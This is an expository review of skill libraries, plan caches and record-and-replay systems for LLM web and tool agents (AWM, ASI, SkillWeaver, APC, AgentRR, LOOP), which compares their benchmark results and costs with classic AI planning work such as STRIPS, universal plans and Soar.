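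In the paper's own tests, ASI used significantly fewer steps than AWM, but the difference in success rate could be due to chance (p = 0.17). A caption in the paper overstates this result by saying that ASI significantly surpassed the other agents on both measures. Text may work better than code when a site changes, because an agent can still follow "sort the results by price" if the sorting options are in a sidebar, but thirty tasks are too few to establish that.

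### SkillWeaver practises before the user arrives

AWM and ASI learn from tasks that users set. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent instead explores a website in advance. The work isn't entirely independent of AWM and ASI, since Zora Zhiruo Wang and Graham Neubig co-wrote all three papers.

In each of 160 rounds per site, the agent tries out a proposed skill or tests an existing one. GPT-4o proposes short, reusable skills, such as looking up a pill by its markings. The agent attempts the skill, a model judges the attempt, and a successful run becomes a Python function. The software then tests the function, with inputs invented by the model if it needs any, and the model corrects errors. The pill function first failed because several buttons on the page matched "Search", so the model rewrote it to identify the right one. Each function is stored with a log of its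 past uses and a description of the page it needs to start from. Before a task, a selection step removes functions that are irrelevant or whose preconditions don't hold.

The library raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%. Zheng and colleagues also gave the finished library to GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, which improved from 9.2% to 14.1%. On 57 tasks across four live websites, success rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or about nine more tasks. The library did not change the success rate on a car site. In four of the nine tasks there, the functions brought the agent to the right page, but it failed at the last steps, which required it to interpret what it saw.

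An agent with a working function still has to recognise when to use it and supply the right values. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, one agent overlooked a function for searching by type of cuisine, which would have worked if it had entered "hamburger". When asked for chocolate chip cookies without nuts, it chose a suitable function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing. An agent following written advice could also enter a search term that fails.

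An agent that explores a live site to practise may do things nobody asked for. Zheng and colleagues instructed their agent not to create accounts or contact other users. During the live tests, they also checked every action by hand before the agent took it.

### Actions that consult the model midway

An action can be a middle option between advice and a fixed sequence if it returns to the model when a choice depends on the page. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) uses actions of this kind. To use a drop-down menu, the software opens it, finds the options that appear, has the model pick one and clicks it. To complete a form, the software has the model choose which fields to fill and what to enter, then review the form before it is submitted. The agent treats each of these procedures as a single action.

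When Hwang and colleagues removed these compound actions, success on a 165-task subset of WebArena fell from 58.8% to 49.1%. Average steps rose from 7.2 to 9.9, and total token use rose by more than a third. The largest drop in success, from 60% to 40%, was in the shop's back office, which has many forms and filters. Removing the actions made no real difference on the map site.

This is a promising way to handle pop-up lists, since the routine is fixed but the model still sees the options. However, people wrote the routines by hand and designed them to work on any site. The experiment supports using actions of this kind, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn to write them from its own runs.

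### WebArena scores in 2026

In September 2024 Wang and colleagues called AWM's 35.5% the best published result on WebArena, but Steel.dev's ranking lists two higher scores from the month before, 37.2% for WebPilot and 57.1% for Jace AI's AWA-1.5. By 24 November 2026 AWM ranked 24th on that list. WebTactix led with 74.3%, followed by OpAgent with 71.6% and ColorBrowserAgent with 71.2%. WebTactix's score excludes 13 tasks and would drop to 73.2% if those counted as failures. The ranking is incomplete. It omits ASI, whose 40.4% would fall between 21st and 22nd place. Another ranking, Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks*, lists cotomi Act at 75.7% in May 2026. Developers reported many of these scores themselves, using different models and amounts of computation.

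WebTactix, the top entry in the ranking, uses a form of tree search, which compares alternative moves before committing to one. It therefore depends on extra deliberation at the time of acting, which a skill library is largely meant to reduce.

Some of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from better models and some from better software around them. Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, reached 58.9% without external tools. On the 165-task subset, Hwang and colleagues' framework scored 46.7% with GPT-4o-mini and 68.7% with GPT-5. GLM-4-32B, the open model they mainly used, scored 19.4% in a minimal framework and 58.8% in theirs. ASI's lead of about four points over AWM was measured with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, and may not carry over to current ones. AWM's own gain was already more than 80% smaller with Claude than with GPT-4.

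## How do plan caches and recorded runs replace fresh planning?

AWM, ASI and SkillWeaver were designed to make agents succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues introduced Agentic Plan Caching (APC) in June 2025 to make agents cheaper to run. When a request resembles an old one, APC has a small model adapt the old plan, so the operator doesn't pay for a large model to write a new one. Record-and-replay systems go further and repeat the old actions, sometimes without calling a model.

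### Why old answers go wrong

Reusing the old answer would save even more computation, but that fails when the answer depends on data outside the request. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from industrial maintenance. A question about the status of work order WO-1234 has the same wording every time, but the answer changes when someone closes the order. Questions about the efficiency sensors on Chiller 6 and Chiller 9 have very similar embeddings but need different data. A question about "yesterday" refers to a different date each day.

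One answer cache has fixed rules that send questions about live conditions past it and convert "yesterday" into a date, and a second model checks each proposed match. In a test of 80 questions, 48 were rewordings of questions already in the cache. The cache returned a stored answer 36 times, and these hits were about 32 times faster than normal runs. However, 9 of the 36 answers belonged to a different question, and the cache missed 21 of the 48 rewordings. Most of the errors involved questions that differed only in the name of a machine or sensor.

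Reusing a stored plan avoids much of the trouble with reusing a stored answer, because the agent looks up the data again. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) applies this to phone assistants, where planning a ticket booking with GPT-4 took about 25 seconds and cost about 7 cents. Their system, AgentReuse, removes the places and dates from each request before comparing it with earlier ones. If it finds a match, it inserts the new values into the old plan. They report a 93% rate of effective reuse on a dataset of real requests, and estimate that about 30% of requests to such assistants are identical or similar to earlier ones.

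Merchant and colleagues correctly object that APC doesn't account for how a template's validity changes over time. But a template for looking up a work order goes out of date only if the procedure changes, for instance when the company moves its work orders to a new system.

### A cache hit in APC, step by step

Zhang and colleagues illustrate APC with a question about Costco's 2019 working capital ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities. Only the actor, Llama-3.1-8B, has access to Costco's accounts. The planner, GPT-4o, first writes several paragraphs breaking down the task, then requests the two totals from the actor, which returns $23,485 million and $23,237 million. GPT-4o writes out its reasoning again, concludes that it has enough information, and answers 1.01.

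The software then stores a template under the keyword "working capital ratio". The template's steps are to get the two totals from the statement of financial position and divide the first by the second.

Later, a user asks for Best Buy's ratio for 2021, and the keyword matches. This time Llama-3.1-8B does the planning as well. In each round, the software gives it the new question, the messages so far and the next template item to rewrite for the new case. The model requests Best Buy's totals, receives $12,540 million and $10,521 million, and answers 1.19. The prompt instructs the small planner to put "N/A" in the field for its reasoning, so it deliberates very little. The template also indicates when to stop, which avoids rounds that an unaided planner might use to request more information.

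APC does not fall back to the large planner after a bad match. If the keyword matches but the template doesn't suit the question, the small planner keeps using the template until it produces an answer or reaches the limit of ten rounds.

It's also unclear which runs APC turns into templates. Zhang and colleagues write that it stores a template only after a run with correct outputs, but their published algorithm stores one after every cache miss without checking the answer. Researchers already have the correct answers in a benchmark, but in ordinary use a person or a model would have to judge each run, as a model does in AWM.

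### Savings on five workloads

Zhang and colleagues tested APC on questions about company accounts (FinanceBench), research papers (QASPER), maths problems with tables (TabMWP), competition maths (AIME) and a mixed set of tasks for general assistants (GAIA). On average, it cut costs by 50.31% and latency by 27.28%, and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of an agent that always used the large planner. On FinanceBench, for example, APC answered 85.5% of questions correctly, compared with 91.0% for that agent.

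The cost saving ranged from about 25% on the 2024 AIME problems to 76% on GAIA. The paper's abstract presents the latency figure as an average over the workloads, but it comes from a single run of 100 FinanceBench questions, in which total time fell from 1,959 to 1,425 seconds. APC spent 216 of those 1,425 seconds writing new templates. Doing that in the background would have increased the time saving to about 38%.

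On GAIA, APC cut the cost from $69.02 to $16.27, while accuracy fell from 37.58% to 36.97%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 165 tasks, which would make the difference one correct answer. The small planner alone scored 19.39%, so APC did much more than pass the work to a weaker model.

The GAIA result is surprising, though, because the tasks differ so much that APC found relatively few matches when it first planned them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the saving to later stages, when the agent revises its plan and can reuse parts of earlier ones. They may be right, but they don't report a hit rate for GAIA, so readers can't check whether reuse was common enough to cut the cost by three-quarters.

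### When a cache pays for itself

A plan cache adds costs of its own, so it saves money only if hits are frequent enough. Let k be the cost of looking up a request, s the cost of storing a new template, p the cost of planning from scratch, r the cost of adapting a stored template, and h the hit rate. Every request costs k to look up. A hit then costs r, and a miss costs p + s. The average cost per request is therefore

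k + hr + (1 − h)(p + s)

Without a cache, each request costs p. The cache is cheaper when

h(p + s − r) > k + s

Researchers weighed a similar trade-off for programs that learned rules, long before language models.

We can estimate the break-even point from the costs that Zhang and colleagues report for FinanceBench. In a run with no hits, finding keywords cost $0.0050 (k), writing templates cost $0.0485 (s), and the large planner cost $3.9227 (p). In the main run, adapting templates cost $0.0168 for the 46% of questions that hit, which would be about $0.0365 if every question had hit (r). These are totals for a whole run, but the number of questions cancels out:

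h > (0.0050 + 0.0485) / (3.9227 + 0.0485 − 0.0365) ≈ 1.4%

The cache would save money even if only one request in 70 found a match. This estimate leaves out the actor's costs and counts a wrong answer as equal to a right one. It agrees well with a test in which Zhang and colleagues limited the cache to a single template. The hit rate was 2%, and the run cost $3.97, slightly less than the $4.03 without a cache.

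The cache needs more hits to save time, because writing a template takes about four seconds. With the single-template cache, the run took 14% longer than with no cache. With ten templates and a hit rate of 13%, the run took roughly as long as it did with no cache.

A new cache starts empty, so the savings also take time to appear, though an operator who knows what users will ask can fill it in advance. In one FinanceBench run, the hit rate was 14% over the first fifth of the questions and 48% over the whole set. The first fifth cost $0.59 and the last fifth $0.21. FinanceBench suits caching, however, because its questions often involve the same ratio for different companies. A service with more varied requests would fill its cache more slowly and get less from it.

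### Accuracy is the tighter limit

The table shows the results on FinanceBench as Zhang and colleagues enlarged the cache, and then as they allowed similar keywords to match.

| Cache setting | Hit rate | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | none | $4.03 | 91.0% |
| 1 template, exact match | 2% | $3.97 | 92.0% |
| 10 templates, exact match | 13% | $3.51 | 88.0% |
| 20 templates, exact match | 28% | $2.95 | 85.0% |
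| 50 templates, exact match | 45% | $1.88 | 86.0% |
| 100 templates, exact match | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Keywords over 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Keywords over 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Every cache in the table is above the break-even hit rate, and the last one saves the most money. But accuracy fell from 92.0% to 85.5% as the cache grew from 1 template to 100, and to 77.0% with the loosest matching, so it would become unacceptable to an operator long before caching stopped saving money.

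Zhang and colleagues report that cache hits don't reduce accuracy, based on APC doing about as well on questions that hit the cache as on questions that missed. But the questions that hit tend to be common types, which may be easier, so the large planner might have done better on them than on the rest.

A fairer test compares the same questions with and without the cache. Accuracy was 91.0% without it and 85.5% with it. The large planner handles the cache misses in both cases, so they shouldn't explain the drop. If the drop came entirely from the hits, accuracy on them fell by about 12 points. The overall difference is only 11 answers out of 200, and some of it could be chance, but the rest of the table shows the same trend.

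The exact-match cache saved $2.17 but produced 11 more wrong answers, a saving of about 20 cents per extra error. That might be acceptable for a service that suggests recipes, but not for one that answers questions about company accounts.

The loss depends heavily on which model adapts the templates. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen-2.5-7B as the small planner, accuracy on FinanceBench rose to 90.0% and the cost fell to $1.66. At least part of the loss therefore came from the adaptation, not the templates. But the same change lowered accuracy on TabMWP from 82.0% to 80.5%, so an operator would have to test each small planner on the intended tasks.

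Storing complete logs instead of templates was less accurate and more expensive than APC. With complete logs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.0% on FinanceBench at a cost of $1.99.

### Other researchers' tests of plan caching in 2026

The least favourable result for APC comes from *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026), which reports hit rates of 0–12% on short requests to personal assistants. Basu argues that a request such as "NVDA price?" has too few words to provide a reliable keyword.

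This is weak evidence against APC, because the model that writes APC's keywords could easily turn "NVDA price?" into "stock price lookup". In one of Basu's main comparisons, APC shares a row with random assignment, and each of the 1,102 requests has its own key, so no request could hit the cache. Basu was also promoting a rival method. He didn't run any agents, so the paper can't show how either method affects completed tasks.

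Basu does make a useful distinction between two properties of a cache key. The first is consistency, the probability that two requests with the same intent get the same key:

P(f(x₁) = f(x₂) | x₁ and x₂ have the same intent)

A plan cache uses a function to turn each request into a key. Consistency is high when requests with the same intent get the same key, which avoids paying for unnecessary planning. Precision is high when requests that share a key also share an intent. If precision is poor, users get the wrong plan. The key doesn't have to describe the request correctly. A cache can file every flight booking under "hotel" and still work, as long as it files hotel bookings under a different key.

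Basu's own method trains a small classifier on eight examples of each intent and uses the cache only when the classifier is confident enough. On a test with eight intents, it could serve 88.0% of requests from the cache and classify 95.4% of those correctly. On a harder test with 20 intents, it classified only 55.7% correctly when it served every request from the cache. Raising the confidence threshold enough to eliminate errors left 9 of the 280 requests served from the cache, a hit rate of 3.2%. At FinanceBench prices, the savings would still cover the cache's cost, but they would be very small.

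*Workload-Aware Caching for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used APC as a baseline in multi-agent systems running Qwen-2.5 and Mistral-small. APC began to show a meaningful improvement only as the cache filled, which fits its slow start on FinanceBench. It also worked well alongside a content cache and with agents running in parallel, since each saves time at a different point.

*AgenticCache* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, raises a separate objection that existing caches don't reduce the number of times an agent calls a model during a task. This is largely true of APC. A cache hit replaces a large planner with a small one, but the agent still calls the small planner and the actor in every round. In the tasks *AgenticCache* covers, certain plans tend to follow certain others, so it uses software that can often predict the next plan from the current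 one.

### AgentRR keeps recordings at two levels

A recorded run can remove many of these calls because it already contains the actions. In *Get Experience from Practice*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose AgentRR, a system meant to make recordings less fragile. The "RR" stands for "record and replay", a technique programmers have long used to reproduce bugs.

AgentRR first records a person or an agent doing a task, including each action and the state of the screen or program around it. A model or a person then summarises one or more recordings as "experience" at two levels. Low-level experience is a script of exact operations, such as clicks or calls to a program, with variables for the values that change. High-level experience describes the plan without relying on a particular page layout. Finally, AgentRR replays the experience on a new task. It tries the low-level script first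 when the software looks the same as it did during recording, because the script is fast. If the script can't do the job, a model works out the individual actions from the high-level plan, which requires a more capable model than the script does.

The second safeguard is a set of *check functions*, which can block an action during replay. Feng and colleagues describe four kinds:

- Flow checks stop the agent from skipping a required stage, such as asking the user to confirm before it pays.
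- Precondition checks confirm that the situation is right for the next action, for instance that the agent has completed the earlier fields a later one depends on.
- Parameter checks compare the values the agent enters with those the user gave.
- Safety checks enforce rules that must hold throughout, including limits on how often the agent repeats a step.

A check can be ordinary code or a written rule that a small model applies. Feng and colleagues intend the checks to be much smaller than the agent's model, so that a person can review them.

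AgentRR's only demonstration is filling in an online form. A user records two runs, one in the order of the fields and one out of order. AgentRR then blocks an attempt to enter the date after the gate, because neither recording did so. The form might require the date before the gate, or the user might just never have tried the other order. Two recordings can't show which is true, so a cautious check will sometimes block a valid action.

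Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI's computer-using agent spent about three minutes on the form and didn't complete it. They describe AgentRR as quick but give neither a time nor a success rate, so the demonstration shows how the design works but provides very little evidence of how well it performs. They acknowledge that pop-ups, different screen sizes and changing page elements still prevent fully reliable replay.

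### LOOP replays without a model

*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, which handles tasks that run on a schedule, such as logging the weather in Beijing every half hour. On the first run, a model calls three tools to get the current time, run a weather script and write the result to a file. The engine records each call with its inputs and result.

The engine then checks whether it can safely turn the recording into a skill. The recording must include at least one step that writes a file, and no result may contain a word that signals an error. The recording also can't include calls to the file-editing tool, because that tool searches for specific old text, which may have changed by the next run.

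If the recording passes, the engine puts slots in place of the details that will vary between runs. It searches the text that the model wrote to the file for results from earlier steps, starting with the longest result. For example, it would replace "Beijing, sunny, 25C" before looking for "Beijing", because replacing the shorter text first would break up the longer one. On later runs, the engine fills the slots with the current time and new results and repeats the calls in the same order, without using a model.

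Wang and colleagues tested the engine using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the first runs. They measured speed on one three-step weather task, which took an average of 7.82 seconds with a model and 0.90 seconds in replay. To test consistency, they replayed one skill 100 times, and every replay called the same tools in the same order. They also deliberately triggered a series of failures.

The paper's title claims 99% success and a 99% cut in token use. Wang and colleagues calculated the success figure rather than measuring it. They assumed that replay fails only if the surrounding infrastructure does, so if the first run is correct, every later run will be too. The 100 identical replays don't support this assumption, because the engine can't change the order of its steps and the replays would have been identical even if the weather script had stopped working.

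The token figure is mostly arithmetic. The savings table is based on an assumed 500 tokens for each run with a model, multiplied by the number of runs in a month, and a single 1,050 tokens for the recording. A task that runs every half hour saves 99.85%, and a daily one saves 93%. On these assumptions, a recording saves tokens overall by the third run. That is plausible for simple, regular jobs, but the table only compares schedules, not different tasks.

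If the first run takes too long or the recording fails a check while the engine is making a skill, a model does the task next time. Wang and colleagues write that the engine returns to ordinary model execution at every point of failure, but in their list of responses, the engine handles a failed replay step by logging the error and trying again at the next scheduled check. This works if the weather service is down for a minute. If someone has moved the weather script, the engine will repeat the same failed call until a person intervenes. AgentRR's fallback is better suited to this case, since a model working from the high-level plan could look for the script elsewhere.

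Some failures don't produce an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the engine doesn't check whether a tool's output still makes sense. If the weather service returned a maintenance notice, the engine could log the notice as the day's weather. A model reading the same output would probably notice the problem. The engine also repeats any inefficiency or poor choice from the first run, because nothing prompts it to record the task again. Wang and colleagues suggest output checks and automatic re-recording as future work.

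## How much deliberation is left when a stored skill runs?

LOOP's replays involve no deliberation, while the model still chooses every click when it follows AWM's text workflows. Systems between these extremes differ in which decisions they make in advance and in what makes the agent stop and deliberate again.

### What each form decides in advance

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) distinguished between executing a plan as a program and following it as a person follows instructions in ordinary language. Someone told to "turn left after the church" has to look for the church, and can adapt if scaffolding covers it. Text advice works like instructions, while a function or a recording works like a program. A plan template is closer to instructions, but in APC a weaker model has to follow it.

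| Stored item | Fixed when stored | Decided at retrieval | Decided while it runs | What brings deliberation back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text advice | A suggested order of steps | Which notes go in the prompt | Every action | It never stops, because the model reads each new page |
| Callable function | The exact steps and any branches | Whether to call it, and with what values | Only what the branches allow | An error, or the end of the function |
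| Plan template | The order of the main steps | Which template matches the request | How to fit each step to the new case and carry it out | A cache miss. After a match, a small model does what thinking there is |
| Recorded run | Every action, and which values can change | Which recording to use | Nothing except the new values | A failed step or check, if the system has a fallback |

A human or model who writes a branch in stored code deliberates in advance, by imagining a situation and deciding how the agent should respond. Voyager's agent keeps walking when a zombie attacks because neither a human nor a model wrote a branch to handle the attack.

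The length of a skill also matters, because more can go wrong in a long stretch without a model call. ASI's functions cover two to five steps, so the model soon sees the page again. Voyager's exploring function can run for a minute, and a LOOP skill runs from start to finish.

Wang and colleagues present LOOP's fixed sequence of steps as a guarantee of reliability, but it also means that a skill can't change its steps in response to the results it gets while running.

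### A list of airports appears

Many booking sites list nearby airports when a user types a city. In the AWM paper, Wang and colleagues use this case to explain why a stored booking function can fail. The function types "New York" and moves to the next field without making the required choice between airports such as JFK and Newark.

Suppose the agent stored its routine before the site added the list, and the user has mentioned a hotel in New Jersey. Newark is probably the right choice.

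With text advice, the model types the city, reads the page again and sees the list. The user's request is still in its prompt, so it can connect the hotel with Newark. AWM's flight workflow leaves a slot for the best option in the pop-up list, so the model can expect to make a choice here. It may still choose badly, such as by taking the top entry, but it has the information it needs.

With a callable function, the result depends on how the site handles the unfinished field. If the list covers the date box, the next click may fail and the function stops with an error. The model then regains control and can finish the form itself. The outcome is worse for the user if the site instead selects the top airport automatically, because the function then returns a normal page of flights to JFK, which gives the model no particular reason to suspect that the airport is wrong.

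A plan template such as "search direct flights from [origin] to [destination]" contains no typing or clicking, so the new list doesn't make it out of date. The actor model has to handle the list instead. In APC, the small planner has the whole request and could pass on the detail about the hotel, but it is also prompted to leave its reasoning blank. A correct booking depends on two small models, the planner and the actor.

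A strict replay repeats the old keystrokes and has the same possible outcomes as the function. LOOP would log an error and try the same thing at the next scheduled time. AgentRR could do better. A check that the form contains an airport code would stop the replay, and a model could then work from the high-level plan. But someone has to think of that check, and if every recording predates the list, nothing in the recordings shows that the check will be needed.

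A function could also pause at the list, let the model choose, and then continue. Hwang and colleagues' compound actions do this with drop-down menus. This seems the best available design for a step whose options vary, provided whoever writes the function knows which step that is.

### Some deliberation moves and some disappears

Wang and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning is most valuable when the model writes a workflow, and adds little when the model repeats it. LOOP puts this into practice, but people did some of the thinking before the model's first run by working out what would go wrong. In the prompt for that run, they instructed the model to fetch the current time first, to read a file before adding to it, and to avoid the file-editing tool. These rules make the run easier to record and repeat.

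ASI instead puts the effort into testing new functions, APC into fitting templates to requests, and Shi and colleagues' Minecraft system into repairs.

Deliberation can also move from one model to another. Feng and colleagues propose that a large model record a task and a small model on a phone replay it. They also suggest letting an untrusted cloud model explore in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes do no damage. A trusted local agent would then replay only the actions that passed a check.

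APC eliminates much more planning cost than it shifts to other steps. On FinanceBench, choosing keywords, writing templates and adapting them cost very little compared with running the large planner. Part of the saving comes from the small model's lower price per word, but the small planner also writes very little, so deliberation falls too. Voyager's library removes less deliberation, because GPT-4 still plans a new program for every task.

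An early decision can't be based on information that doesn't exist yet. In the airport example, even if a very capable model had written the booking function and tested it ten times, the function would still have failed once the site changed.

### STRIPS saved its plans in 1972

STRIPS was a planning program for a wheeled robot at Stanford Research Institute. The robot moved between rooms and pushed boxes. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions, the facts the action makes true, and the facts it makes false. Pushing a box through a door, for example, requires that the robot and the box be in the same room and that the door connect that room to the next. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that led from the present facts to the goal.

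In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) let STRIPS save a finished plan as a *macro-operator*, which the planner could later use as a single action or take apart for useful pieces. They tested this on a sequence of five problems. The table gives times in minutes and seconds.

| Problem | Without saved plans | With saved plans | Part of that spent generalising the new plan |
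|---|---|---|---|
| Push two boxes together, then change rooms | 3:05 | 3:05 | 1:00 |
| The same with other boxes, starting next door | 9:42 | 3:54 | 1:32 |
| Go through two doors, one of them closed | 7:03 | 6:34 | 1:16 |
| Push three boxes together | 14:09 | 4:37 | 1:37 |
| Cross to a fourth room and pair up four boxes | no solution | 9:13 | 3:24 |

Saved plans cut the total time for the first four problems from about 34 minutes to 18. They saved little time on the problem with the closed door, where STRIPS had to fit a new step between pieces of an old plan. Fikes and colleagues designed the sequence to show macro-operators at work, so the results are weak evidence about how often old plans would help with arbitrary tasks. Using saved plans reduced deliberation but also shifted some of it to preparing new plans for storage, which took about a third of the system's total time across the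 five problems.

Part of that preparation was deciding which details could safely vary. Fikes and colleagues explain why STRIPS couldn't simply replace every name with a slot. If one step uses a push that only moves boxes from room R2 to room R1, the robot can start anywhere but must go to R2 first, so "R2" can't become a slot. STRIPS repeated its proof that each step's preconditions would hold, with slots in place of names, and kept whatever restrictions the proof required.

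The second danger arose with a plan that pushed two boxes to two places. If the same box filled both slots, the plan would appear to put it in two places at once. The software therefore added a condition that the final positions held only if the boxes were different.

The model that writes APC's templates doesn't do this kind of proof. If a booking site sells only flights from Edinburgh, the model could still replace "Edinburgh" with "[origin]". The template would then match a request for flights from Leeds and send the agent to a site that doesn't sell them.

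### Finding the right place in a plan

The robot also needed to tell whether a plan was still working. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an executor called PLANEX1. Before each action, it looks for the part of the plan that fits the current state of the world.

For each step, the system works out a *kernel*, the set of facts that must be true now for the rest of the plan to succeed. Let Pᵢ be the facts that step i needs, and Aᵢ the facts that step i makes true. For a plan of n steps, the last kernel, Kₙ₊₁, contains the facts the goal needs. The others follow by working backwards:

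Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ)

In words, the facts needed before a step are its own preconditions, plus everything needed afterwards that the step won't supply.

The executor tests the kernels from the end of the plan towards the beginning. If the final kernel is true, the task is done. Otherwise it runs the step corresponding to the latest true kernel. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

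A *triangle table* stores the same information compactly. Each row lists the facts that one step needs, and each column lists the facts that one step makes true for later steps. An extra column on the left lists facts that must be true from the start. Many kernels share facts, and the table lets the executor test each shared fact only once.

Fikes traces what the system should do, without reporting a real run, when the robot has to push three boxes together using a partly wrong map. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into a box missing from the map. It takes a picture, updates the map and tries again by a different route. It then discovers that the first box is already next to the second, so the executor skips the step of pushing them together.

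Next the robot finds that a door shown as open on the map is closed. No kernel is true, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room. The detour only has to make one of the old kernels true, and the robot then finishes with the last step of the original plan.

The method can be applied to the flight form. Take a plan with three steps: type the destination, enter the date, and press "search".

- Before typing, the form must be open.
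- Before entering the date, the form must contain a valid destination.
- Before pressing "search", it must contain a valid destination and a date.
- At the end, the page must show flights for that destination and date.

After the agent types "New York", the site shows its list and no airport is selected. The executor tests the conditions from the bottom up and finds only the first one true, so it types "New York" again. In Fikes's example, repeating an action helps because the robot has learned about the obstacle between attempts. On the booking site, repeating the action would bring up the same list, so the executor would need to call a model after a set number of repeats. Even so, it would never press "search" with no airport selected, which the stored function might do.

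The test depends on how the facts are worded. If the site automatically chooses JFK when the user wants a different airport, "contains a valid destination" is still true and the agent carries on. To catch the error, the condition would have to be "contains the airport the user wants," and checking that requires some deliberation.

Fikes and colleagues observed that many of these problems would go away if the system replanned from scratch after every step, but they thought this would take far too much computation. An ordinary language-model agent does roughly this, since the model reads the whole situation before every action. Plan caches and recordings exist because this still takes a lot of computation.

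### Universal plans and Ginsberg's objection

A saved STRIPS plan covers one route to a goal. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) instead proposed a program that would take a goal and work out in advance how to respond to whatever situation arose. Schoppers's thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), contrasts this with committing to one future course of events, as a strict replay does.

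Schoppers imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them over. With a universal plan, the robot looks at the blocks, finds the response for that arrangement and carries it out, however the blocks got there.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such a plan would usually be impossibly large. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out at once. An agent with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. If it has a actions that it can switch on or off, the number of possible universal plans is

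(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could represent these plans. A circuit with g gates, each with two inputs, can take at most this many forms:

16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + a)

A circuit with g gates, n sensors and a actions has 2g + a connections. Each gate can be one of 16 types, and each connection can come from any gate or sensor. Every plan can have its own circuit only if there are at least as many circuits as plans, so g has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. With a single action, the minimum is about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

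This result applies to typical functions, and a useful plan might be much simpler. But Ginsberg argued that real planning problems often aren't simple in this way. If the baby keeps moving the same block, for example, a person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in another room. The choice could even depend on whose baby it is, because people find it easier to discipline their own. He concluded that an effective agent has to observe and think before it acts.

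Ginsberg's test case was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 (9!) possible situations. Nils Nilsson had produced a universal plan for it, but he gave the agent special sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move next. Ginsberg thought this made the success unsurprising, because working out what the sensors reported was the hard part of the problem. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied with Blockhead, a program that he reported could solve the same problem efficiently. He used it to argue that Ginsberg's objection didn't extend to Pengi, Chapman's earlier system.

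Schoppers's reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), presented the stored reactions as a cache. Each entry covers a class of situations, and the agent uses memory to save time when it acts. Schoppers favored neither extreme of this tradeoff, but he thought agents should use more memory than Ginsberg would allow.

The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg had never denied that an agent could prepare for all reasonably likely situations, as long as it planned afresh for the others or accepted permanent limits. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

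Jonsson and Backstrom (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, gave a more rigorous answer. They proved that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, some families of problems have no universal plan that is small, responds quickly, and always reaches the goal when the goal is reachable. "Small" and "quickly" mean that the plan's size and response time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The result holds even for restricted problems in which actions never undo anything and have at most two preconditions.

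A plan is easy to construct in principle if it doesn't have to be both small and fast. One solution, which is pure stored reaction, is an enormous table that the agent can consult quickly. Another, which is pure deliberation, is a small program that works out the shortest plan from the present state, takes the first step and repeats, though this may take extremely long.

### Soar turned solved problems into rules

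Soar, a program that solves problems with condition–action rules, combined the two. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) describes how it learns. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it reaches an *impasse* and works on the difficulty as a separate problem. Once it has a result, it creates a new rule, called a *chunk*. The rule's conditions are the facts the result depended on, and its action produces the result. In a similar situation later, the rule fires and Soar doesn't have to solve the problem again.

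If no rule determines what to do next, Soar reaches another impasse and starts deliberating. An agent with a skill library needs some other signal to start deliberating, such as an error or a failed search, and the airport example shows how a run can go wrong without producing one.

Soar and STRIPS could also derive a stored item's conditions from a record of how they solved the problem. A language model doesn't produce a comparable record. It may write down its reasons for choosing an airline's calendar over the text box, but that text isn't a proof and may leave out a fact the choice depended on.

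### How well do the old arguments fit skill libraries?

Ginsberg's argument about size has little force against the systems described so far, because AWM and APC store only a few workflows or templates and leave every other situation to a model. Nilsson suggested the same arrangement in 1989, with "plan" as one of the actions in a stored table. In a plan cache, the model plans when there is a miss.

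Ginsberg thought such a system would spend most of its effort on situations with no stored plan, and comparatively little on looking up plans. Results on FinanceBench support this view, since planning from scratch cost nearly 800 times as much as finding keywords.

His complaint about Nilsson's sensors is also relevant to APC, whose lookup table can be simple because a language model first reduces each request to a keyword. This division of labour is useful, but the model has done the difficult part before the lookup starts. If the model chooses the wrong keyword, the lookup cannot correct the error.

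Ginsberg also pointed out that an incomplete plan needs explicit labels for the situations it doesn't cover. Otherwise the agent will keep using it there. Many skill libraries have this problem, including APC, which has no way to abandon a bad match.

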